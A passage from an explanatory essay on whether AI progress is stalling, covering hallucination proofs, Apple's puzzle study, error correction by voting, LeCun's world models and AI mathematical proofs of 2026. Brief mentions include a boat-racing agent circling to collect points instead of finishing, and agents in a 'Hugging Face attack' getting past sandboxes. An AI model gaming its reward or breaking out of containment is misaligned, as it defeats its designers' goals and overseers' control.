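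Problems outside P also do little to support the plateau claim. If P ≠ NP, as most theorists believe, no chain of thought of polynomial length can solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. That limit would apply to every conventional computer, whatever kind of AI it ran. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that there were no good approaches to it.

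### Counting operations in a single answer

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, try to derive a much broader limit from the amount of computation a transformer performs. For an input of *N* tokens, represented by vectors of length *d*, they put the number of operations at about *N*²*d*, whatever the question is. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, performed the same 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token input whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or posed an equation. They conclude that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" on any task that takes *n*³ operations or more, where *n* is less than *N*. Their proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, according to which some problems can be solved in a longer time but not in a shorter one.

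The 1965 theorem is correct, but it does not support this conclusion. It applies to a machine whose running time is fixed in advance, but a language model runs again for every token it writes. At the rate Sikka and Sikka measured, each token takes about 6.4 billion operations, so a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens adds roughly 600 times as many operations as the original 17-token pass.

One of their examples doesn't support their claim, even for a model limited to a single pass. They say that a model cannot correctly multiply large matrices, because the ordinary method takes *n*³ multiplications for two *n* × *n* matrices. But the prompt has to contain both matrices, and two 100 × 100 matrices take up at least 20,000 tokens. By their formula, the model can then perform at least 400 million operations, even before multiplying by *d*, while the task needs only one million multiplications.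 The model could still get the answer wrong, but the proof depends on it having too few operations.

Sikka and Sikka give two reasons for doubting that reasoning models escape the limit. Their first reason is that each step of a reasoning model still has the same low complexity. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 result answers this, because a long series of simple steps can perform a complex calculation, as an ordinary processor does. Their second reason is that companies allow far fewer reasoning tokens than hard problems need. This is a fair practical objection, but allowing more tokens would weaken it. They present both reasons as intuitions and leave a rigorous analysis to later work.

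Sikka and Sikka also argue that one agent cannot reliably check another's work, since checking can be harder than the task. Their example is finding a salesperson's shortest route through 20 cities. Checking that a route is the shortest by comparing it with every alternative would mean examining about 10<sup>17</sup> routes, but a method published in 1962 builds the best route from the best partial routes in about 400 million steps. An agent with a command line can write and run a program that does this. Sikka and Sikka concede that their limits apply to individual models and that several models working together can do more, so even if their theorem held, it would not cover the systems that companies sell.

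### Proofs that models must hallucinate

Other proofs are meant to show that every language model must sometimes hallucinate, meaning state something false or unsupported as if it were true. Several use a diagonal argument, a method that goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Georg Cantor. If we number all possible models and all possible questions 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can define the right answer to each question as something other than what the model with the same number answers. Every model then gets at least one question wrong.

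The argument is valid, but its "right answers" are arbitrary and may not correspond to any fact a person would ask about. It covers every computer program, so it gives no reason to expect worse results from transformers than from other designs. It also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, although a model that says this has stated nothing false. Most importantly, it does not show how often errors occur. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point in its title and warns that the practical meaning of diagonal proofs needs careful discussion.

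*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies how often algorithms err when they must produce correct strings of an unknown language but may keep making some errors forever. It proves that a higher permitted error rate makes additional collections of languages possible to generate. For some collections, an adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string. These results describe worst cases against an adversary, so they don't predict how often a chatbot will invent a court case.

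*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) attributes false statements to the transformer in particular. It argues that attention relates words to other words with no access to the world, so the design itself produces false but fluent statements, which return even after further training. If the architecture alone determined the rate of false statements, leading transformer models should have similar rates.

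Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measured how often models give a wrong answer instead of declining when they lack the correct one. Across leading models in the autumn of 2026, this rate ranged from 4% to 59%. Not every company discloses its architecture, but differences between transformers and other designs are unlikely to explain such a wide range. Companies can lower the rate by training models to decline more often. A low rate does not mean that a model can answer more questions correctly, since a model that always declined would score 0%. But a model that reliably declines when it lacks the answer avoids most of the harm that hallucinations cause.

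### Apple's puzzle experiment

Proofs about idealised networks don't show how well real models reason in long sequences. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this with puzzles. They distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks because models may have seen the questions during training. They noted that people did better on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, while the models did worse. Puzzles let them raise the difficulty one step at a time and check every move with a simulator.

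They used four puzzles:

- In the **Tower of Hanoi**, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution has 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves.
- In **Checker Jumping**, red and blue checkers in a row change places by sliding into the empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. With *n* checkers of each colour this takes at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
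- In **River Crossing**, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In **Blocks World**, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern by moving only the top block of a stack.

The team mainly compared models with and without long chains of thought. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both modes and compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

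On easy puzzles, the standard models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models deteriorated sharply beyond about eight disks, according to the summary in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Shojaee and colleagues were surprised that the models began to write less reasoning near the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left, and that giving them an explicit algorithm for the puzzle did not help.

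Within weeks, some critics objected that the models had failed because their token limit was too low to write out the answer. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, wrote a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Their accuracy was very high, and they used under 5,000 tokens. The full solution has 32,767 moves, so no model could have listed them all within a budget of 64,000 tokens, which allows fewer than two tokens per move.

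Lack of space does not explain the failures on smaller puzzles, because eight disks need only 255 moves, which leaves about 250 tokens for each. The program is also weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems, because the recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise and must appear many times in the training data. The test shows that the models knew the method, but Shojaee and colleagues had shown that the same kind of model could not reliably carry it out move by move.

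*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* found that some of the puzzles had no solution, which is a more basic mistake. In River Crossing, a boat that holds three people cannot take six or more pairs across under these rules, so a zero on those puzzles is not evidence about a model's reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* adds that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, but a shorter puzzle of another kind can require searching through many possibilities. This may be why models could make over 100 correct moves in one puzzle and fail much sooner in another.

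The replies remove much of the evidence for the collapse, but the failure at around eight disks remains. A model that has learned the rule for every move can still fail there if it occasionally makes a small mistake.

### How errors multiply

LeCun, who wants to replace language models with systems built on world models, has made this a general argument against generating text token by token. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability *e*, that the steps are independent, and that one mistake ruins the result. The probability that all *n* steps succeed is then:

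$$P = (1 - e)^n$$

*P* falls towards zero as *n* grows, however small *e* is. The table gives the formula's results for the shortest solutions of the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% accuracy per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

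The zeros in the last row are rounded, but even the largest of those probabilities is far below one in a trillion trillion.

The 99% column looks like the collapse in Apple's experiment. A model with that accuracy would solve most puzzles with five disks and almost none with nine. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so the same error rate on every move produces a sudden fall in the share of puzzles solved. The formula doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, so it probably accounts for only part of the collapse.

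The same arithmetic can make progress look slower than it is. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the model could finish tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* against people who see a plateau in scores on short tasks.

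### Correcting errors by voting

LeCun's conclusion holds only if nothing corrects a mistake after it happens, but in ordinary text mistakes are often corrected. A sentence can continue in many acceptable ways, and a reasoning model can detect an error a few lines later and go back to correct it. Even when a model cannot detect its own mistakes, repeated attempts can remove them.

Suppose that three independent attempts at each step vote on the answer. The majority is wrong only if two or three of the attempts are wrong:

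$$e_{\text{vote}} = 3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of error, a majority vote of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time. Voting triples the computation and makes errors more than 30 times rarer. In the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, it raises the chance of a perfect solution from 0.003% to about 74%. If each attempt is 99.9% accurate, voting raises that chance from 36% to 99.7%. The error shrinks exponentially as votes are added, so the number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Long tasks therefore need not fail, provided that someone can break them into steps and supply enough computation for the votes.

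Voting helps only where the right answer is more common than the alternatives. If a misconception makes a model get a particular step wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three gets it wrong about 65% of the time. Separate copies of one model are likely to share its misconceptions, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested voting on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Its system, MAKER, gave each of the 1,048,575 moves to a separate agent and sampled answers until one had enough votes. After the first three rounds of voting, which accounted for most of the cost, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially until none remained. Every move was correct. MAKER also solved the puzzle under a simpler rule, in which the first answer to get three votes wins.

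A simple calculation suggests why so few votes were enough. If each agent is wrong 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, a wrong answer reaches three votes first about once in 100 million moves. A run of a million moves would then succeed about 99% of the time. If each agent were wrong 1% of the time, the same run would contain about ten errors. In practice, a few moves needed many more votes than the others, which suggests that errors on those moves were correlated. The system reduced this problem by "red-flagging" suspicious responses and discarding them before they counted as votes.

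The result refutes the claim that errors in a long series of model outputs must accumulate until the task fails. It does not test the harder part of most long tasks, which is dividing the work into steps, because people had done that beforehand. They knew the method, each step was small, and every step had an answer that separate agents could express in the same way. In a research project, someone has to decide what the steps are, and if the plan is wrong, the agents may follow it without error and still fail. Votes are also harder to count when correct answers look different, as sound paragraphs or working programs usually do.

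### Errors that lead to more errors

The simple formula can also be too optimistic, because a model's earlier mistakes can affect its later steps. Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning by giving models the plan and the knowledge a long task required, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Models were more likely to make mistakes when the text they were reading already contained their earlier ones. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and it was separate from the general difficulty of handling long texts.

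Self-conditioning would make the error rate rise during a task, so success would fall faster than (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup> predicts. If the error rate were constant, an agent's chance of success would halve after every fixed number of steps. Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, which supports the view that scale alone will not fix every weakness. But models that wrote a chain of thought were less affected, and could carry out much longer tasks in one go. Giving each step to a separate agent, as MAKER did, should also help, because an agent that does not see the earlier mistakes cannot imitate them.

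Much newer models still lose track during long calculations. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* tested four models from 2026: Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Each model had to report the final values of variables after a long series of updates. The test presented the same problems in six forms, such as lines of code, spreadsheet cells and people moving between rooms. All four models did well when each variable kept its first value or when new values replaced old ones. When updates added to a variable's current value or swapped values between variables, accuracy fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

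The proofs about a single pass cannot fully explain these failures, since reasoning models can write down intermediate values. But a complete record of a very long series takes many tokens, and one wrong entry can make everything after it wrong. Similar problems arise in real software. For short programs from CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, the researchers counted the steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final output. In many of the programs, a change at almost any step could affect it.

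The test required the models to give the answer, and all six of its forms were written as text. An agent with a command line could copy the updates into a short program, as the models did with the 15-disk puzzle, and let the computer keep track. That works only when the agent can state the rules exactly. In a long negotiation or a laboratory project, the agent has to keep track of changes by reading and writing notes, and no program can identify which notes are wrong.

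## LeCun's case that language models need replacing

Voting and longer chains of thought reduce mistakes in work that text describes well, but Yann LeCun's main objection to language models is that text leaves out most of what people know about the world. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and spent 12 years as chief AI scientist at Meta. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes how he left to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion.

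In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but that most information in the physical world is much harder to predict (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). A teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. In a lecture that Fortune (2026) quotes, LeCun said that AI systems "fool us into thinking they are smart because they manipulate language" but are helpless in the physical world.

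### Comparing text with eyesight

LeCun supports his view with a comparison of data volumes, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) takes from an interview. He puts nearly all the public text on the internet at 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes per second:

$$20 \text{ to } 30 \text{ trillion tokens} \times 3 \text{ bytes} = 60 \text{ to } 90 \text{ terabytes}$$

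$$16{,}000 \text{ hours} \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds} \times 2 \text{ megabytes} \approx 115 \text{ terabytes}$$

LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes. By his figures, a four-year-old has taken in as much data through sight as the largest models get from text. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The total for text may be too low. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web contains 510 trillion tokens, which at three bytes each would be roughly 1,500 terabytes, although not all of that text is usable.

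A more serious problem is that byte counts include redundant data, and much of what a child sees is almost the same as a moment earlier. Uncompressed high-definition video takes up nearly 190 megabytes per second, and streaming services reduce that to less than one with little visible loss. The optic nerve's signal is probably less redundant, because the retina has already compressed it. Text is redundant too. At the loss floor of 1.82 in the corrected scaling law, an ideal predictor needs only about 2.6 bits to record each token, while LeCun counts 24. His 60 to 90 terabytes of text would then contain 7 to 10 terabytes of unpredictable information. The child's total would be about 6 terabytes if 95% of the optic nerve's signal were predictable, and about 1 if 99% were. The comparison therefore depends on how predictable that signal is, which LeCun's arithmetic leaves out.

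Redundancy can still help a learner. A system can learn how objects move by predicting one part of a scene from another, which works only because the parts are related. Random noise has no redundancy, so a system can't learn anything from it.

People born blind receive none of the 115 terabytes, yet they learn to speak, reason and do advanced mathematics, so human intelligence does not require this much visual data. Their example does not prove that text would be enough, because they also learn about objects through touch, sound and movement. Visual data is not sufficient either, since a cat takes in years of it and never learns to speak. Some of the difference between cats and people is innate. Transformer mentions that babies only minutes old prefer to look at shapes arranged like a face.

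LeCun's conclusion also applies only to systems that learn from text alone, and many developers now use other data as well. *Atlas* (2026) describes a transformer that World Labs, the company founded by Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, trained from scratch on text, images, video and three-dimensional scenes. Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta trained a world model, *V-JEPA 2* (2025), on more than a million hours of video. That is over 60 times the number of hours a four-year-old has been awake, though at low resolution, and the model still cannot do most of what a four-year-old can. A shortage of sensory data therefore cannot fully explain the gap between such models and children.

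The comparison with teenage drivers is a better argument because it concerns how much a learner gets out of each hour of experience. Learners in Florida must log 50 supervised hours at the wheel. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, according to Transformer, and still make strange mistakes. LeCun thinks teenagers need so little practice because they have already learned how the physical world behaves from years of watching and handling objects, and he wants machines to start with the same knowledge.

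### Predicting a summary of the scene

Video is harder to predict than text partly because there are far more possibilities for the next frame than for the next token. A language model can give a probability to each of the 100,000 or so tokens in its vocabulary, but no network can do this for every possible colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, because the number of such images has more than 470,000 digits. Video generators avoid the problem by producing one plausible image, but they have to fill in every detail, including unpredictable ones that rarely matter. Assran and colleagues give the example of the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

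LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a compressed representation of the missing or future part of a scene, so it can ignore details that nobody could predict. V-JEPA 2 learned from video in four steps:

1. Software divides a clip into small patches and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible patches into vectors.
3. A second network, the predictor, uses these vectors to predict the vectors of the hidden patches.
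4. Another copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the correct vectors. The training program then adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the error.

The error is:

$$\lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1$$

Here *x* is the clip with patches missing and *y* is the complete clip. *E* is the encoder, *Ē* is its copy, *P* is the predictor, and Δ marks the positions of the hidden patches. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and correct numbers, over the hidden patches only.

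The encoder could produce the same vector for every clip. The predictor would then always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, Assran and colleagues set the copy's weights to a slowly moving average of the first encoder's weights instead of training the copy directly. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, found a simpler method, which adds a penalty unless the vectors spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. Their model has only 15 million parameters, trains on one graphics chip in a few hours, and plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks.

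The encoder and predictor in V-JEPA 2 are both transformers. LeCun proposes a different training goal and a different way to choose actions, and neither requires abandoning the transformer design introduced in 2017. V-JEPA 2 falls outside the plateau claim only because it does not predict text.

### What V-JEPA 2 did with robot arms

A model trained only to fill in missing video cannot predict the effects of its own actions. Assran and colleagues therefore kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and a record of the arm's movements. Given the current scene and a proposed movement, the predictor outputs a representation of the next frame. They named this version V-JEPA 2-AC.

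To give the robot a task, the researchers supply a photograph of the desired result. A planning program then looks for the action *a* that minimises the distance to the goal:

$$\lVert P(a; s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

In this formula *s* is the position of the arm, *z* represents the current camera image, and *z<sub>g</sub>* represents the photograph. The program tries 800 random movements in the model, keeps those that end closest to the goal, and samples 800 more around them. After ten rounds the arm makes the chosen movement, and the program plans again from the new camera image.

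The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. They compared it with Octo, which learns to copy demonstrated movements without simulating their results. Octo had trained on over a million robot recordings before the researchers trained it further on the same collection of arm videos. Each percentage comes from 20 attempts.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
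|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

In one laboratory, the researchers also tested Cosmos, a model that plans by generating video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed a pick-and-place task. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes later work that attributes JEPA's success at planning to the combination of predicting representations instead of pixels and taking the proposed action as an input.

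These are good results from very little robot data, but the tasks were short, and people had divided the longer ones into steps. For each pick-and-place task, the researchers supplied photographs of the object in the gripper, near its destination and then in place. The system switched from one photograph to the next after a fixed number of movements. It spent nearly five minutes planning the 18 movements it used to move a cup. The researchers also had to try several camera positions before they found one that worked well.

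Assran and colleagues add that prediction errors accumulate in longer plans and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. The first problem closely resembles LeCun's own objection to generating text token by token. Taking a new camera image after each movement limits the accumulation of errors, much as a language-model agent can run a program and read the result before continuing.

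AMI Labs, which LeCun launched in March 2026, has mainly published research so far. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Improving them will take far more data, and suitable video is harder to find than text. Some companies pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

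### Whether text predictors form world models anyway

LeCun's case would be weaker if models that predict sequences already build world models. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested this with Othello, a game in which players flip each other's discs by trapping them between their own. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games written as lists of moves. The data included neither the board nor the rules, yet the model's preferred move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check that it had not memorised the games, they trained another copy, leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four opening moves. That copy made illegal moves 0.02% of the time.

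They then looked for the board inside the network by training a probe, a small separate network, to classify each square as black, white or empty from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Next they altered the internal activity until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. Othello-GPT's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which is evidence that the model used this representation to predict moves.

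Later studies strengthened the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network records discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, and that simple vector arithmetic can edit its representation of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found similar board representations in all of them.

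The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models chose legal turns nearly 100% of the time and often found the shortest route. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' outputs contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. The models also did much worse when they had to take detours.

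Vafa and colleagues showed why a high rate of legal moves can mislead. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs tall, until every column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because most columns still have room. The researchers' tests compare longer sequences. For example, two routes that end at the same intersection should allow the same onward journeys, and the taxi models often failed this test.

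Some of the failure came from the particular networks tested. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi task and found that making the networks deeper helped substantially, while making them wider barely helped. This fits the proofs about tracking swapped objects.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of one of the original taxi models and found an accurate map. For 99.4% of intersections, the internal representation encoded exactly which turns were legal. When they changed the model's recorded position to an intersection next to the destination, it usually took the correct final turn from there. They also found a "goal compass" that encoded the direction of the destination.

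The model went wrong because it lost track of its position on this map. It stored more than 4,500 intersections in vectors of 1,600 numbers, so the representations overlapped. Late in a long ride with the destination still far away, the signal for the true position weakened, and the signal for another intersection could overpower it. The model might then choose a turn that was legal only at the other intersection. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test. Removing the competing signals reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

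These experiments show that next-token prediction can produce a world model. But the models trained on millions of examples, and Othello and the streets of Manhattan have fixed rules and a limited number of positions, while the physical world is much less orderly. An accurate map is also not enough for reliable navigation if the model keeps losing track of the car's position, and the Manhattan model made an illegal turn on about a quarter of rides with forced detours. LeCun can reasonably ask for more reliability, but his own kind of system has a similar weakness outside its training conditions.

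### Models that keep learning after training

World models can fail after small changes in lighting or friction, according to *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), a study by LeCun and other researchers at New York University and AMI Labs. This is partly because developers normally stop adjusting a world model's weights after training, as they do with language models. If a block slides further than the model predicts, the model repeats the mistake on the next attempt.

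AdaJEPA keeps learning while it acts. It predicts the result of an action, performs the action and compares the prediction with what happened. It then makes one small adjustment to the last layers of its networks, using the five most recent observations, and plans again. The researchers tested it on simulated tasks, such as pushing a block into position. When the block had a shape absent from the training data, the success rate nearly doubled. The gain was smaller when they coloured the block or its target outline red, probably because the model relied on colour to tell the two apart.

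AdaJEPA starts each new attempt with its original weights, so it loses everything it learned during the last one. The experiment therefore does not show that a world model could get better at a job over months, as a human employee does. Language-model agents can save notes, which partly substitute for this kind of learning but do not change the network itself. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work that updates language models while they are in use, so continual learning might improve language models as much as it helps to replace them.

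### What other critics think is missing

Richard Sutton and David Silver think AI systems should learn mainly from experience. Sutton helped develop the mathematics of reinforcement learning, and Silver, his former doctoral student, led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind until 2026. Silver's best evidence is AlphaZero, which beat the leading chess program in 2017 without studying any human games. In April 2026 he raised over $1 billion for a new company, Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence without imitating human data. According to Transformer, the company has no product and probably will not have one for a long time.

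AlphaZero had exact rules, a clear winner and as much practice as its designers could pay for. Most human work offers none of these. An accurate world model could supply the practice by letting an agent try actions in simulation, so LeCun's and Silver's ideas could work together. But somebody still has to decide what counts as success. In an early OpenAI experiment, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that language models may be safer than systems that learn only from their own experience, because they absorb roughly ordinary human values from text.

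Researchers in neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and concepts, worry more about originality. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who runs Unreasonable Labs, compares a language model to a net that always has holes, however fine the weave. He thinks a fixed network can recombine what it has learned but cannot invent truly new concepts, so he wants to add a network of concepts that can change after training. His company's example is a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. The example is not very convincing, because a reporter for Transformer got a similar design from Claude Opus 4.8, and scientists had been publishing such designs for decades.

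Demis Hassabis gave roughly even odds that one or two ideas are still missing, and he thinks existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. None of the critics has yet built a system that rivals language models at general intellectual work, and they disagree about what to build, so their doubts deserve more weight than any of their proposed remedies.

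### Human-level AI by another route

Even if LeCun is right about language models, his argument does not limit AI in general. He expects machines to reach human level once they can understand the physical world, and he is trying to build such machines. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) called the model a step towards "advanced machine intelligence", and AMI Labs is named after the phrase's initials.

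Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point for the opposite purpose. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page on the book's website, says it is unclear whether they could, but that other approaches may soon succeed even if language models do not. It also says researchers have already overcome one supposed limit of language models, that they could reason only in a single pass. The book discusses language models because they are the approach that currently works, but its warning applies to superintelligence of any design.

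LeCun rejects the warning. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and he blamed the Hugging Face attack on badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. That is a claim about how well people can control AI systems. His arguments about text and eyesight do not support it, and it would have to hold for the more capable machines he hopes to build.

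## The mathematical proofs of 2026

LeCun acknowledges that language models do very well at mathematics, and in 2026 AI systems proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades. These proofs are good evidence against the plateau claim, because the answers were not in any system's training data. They are also relevant to the persistence claim, because some came from a single instruction and others from days or weeks of work.

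The change was fast. In 2025 a team of mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on language models, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). One team member thought an expert might have found any one of the improvements in a few months. By September 2026 an internal OpenAI model had settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. It proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* also describes rumours about the proof's origins, which OpenAI denied.

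### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to the news site Retraction Watch.

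One of the 372 results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is as hard as finding an exact answer. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first impressions of Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found that the proof relied on a bizarre new code, and that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help.

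The model made progress on about 9% of the problems. The share it solved completely must be lower, but these were open research problems. In most cases nobody steered the model or sent it back after a failure, so patient human coaching cannot explain most of the results. Long computation still might. One prompt can start a run of two minutes or two weeks, so the number of prompts, which measures how much people intervened, is a poor guide to how long the model worked.

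Tirelessness helps explain the number of results. A mathematician spending a week on each problem would need 77 years to try all 4,000, whereas OpenAI could try them all and publish the successes. But the yield also depends on ability, since a weaker model could have made the same 4,000 attempts and solved almost nothing.

### What a proof assistant checks

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics. Lean is a proof assistant, a language in which an author writes out a theorem and every step of its proof. A small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter how anyone found the proof. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this still assumes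 that the kernel works correctly and that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Independently written kernels can help check the first assumption, and people can check the second by reading the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

Writing such code is laborious because Lean requires details that mathematicians skip. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of proving that a computer can quickly combine several strings of bits. Fortnow had left this step out when he wrote up the proof the year before because it was so obvious, but a formal version has to describe the steps of a Turing machine. He used this difficulty to explain why one of OpenAI's results, on whether random choices help computers with very little memory, had no Lean proof, though OpenAI had released one by the time he published the post.

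### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false. Each condition involves three variables, for example "*A* is true, or *B* is false, or *C* is true". The task is to find out whether any assignment of values meets all the conditions. With *n* variables there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> assignments, so each extra variable doubles the work of trying them all. Researchers had found faster methods, but the time these took still grew as 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for some fixed *c* above zero. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method has this limitation, a conjecture known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

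OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Both companies' papers give an algorithm whose running time is, apart from less important factors:

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n \,/ \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

As *n* grows, the fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*, but this happens extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and a hidden constant of 1, the fraction equals 1 at 65,536 variables, which is no better than trying every assignment. It is still 0.5 when *n* has 78 digits, and older methods already achieve about 0.39. The algorithm is useless in practice, but it disproves a hypothesis that, by Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume in this form or a stronger one.

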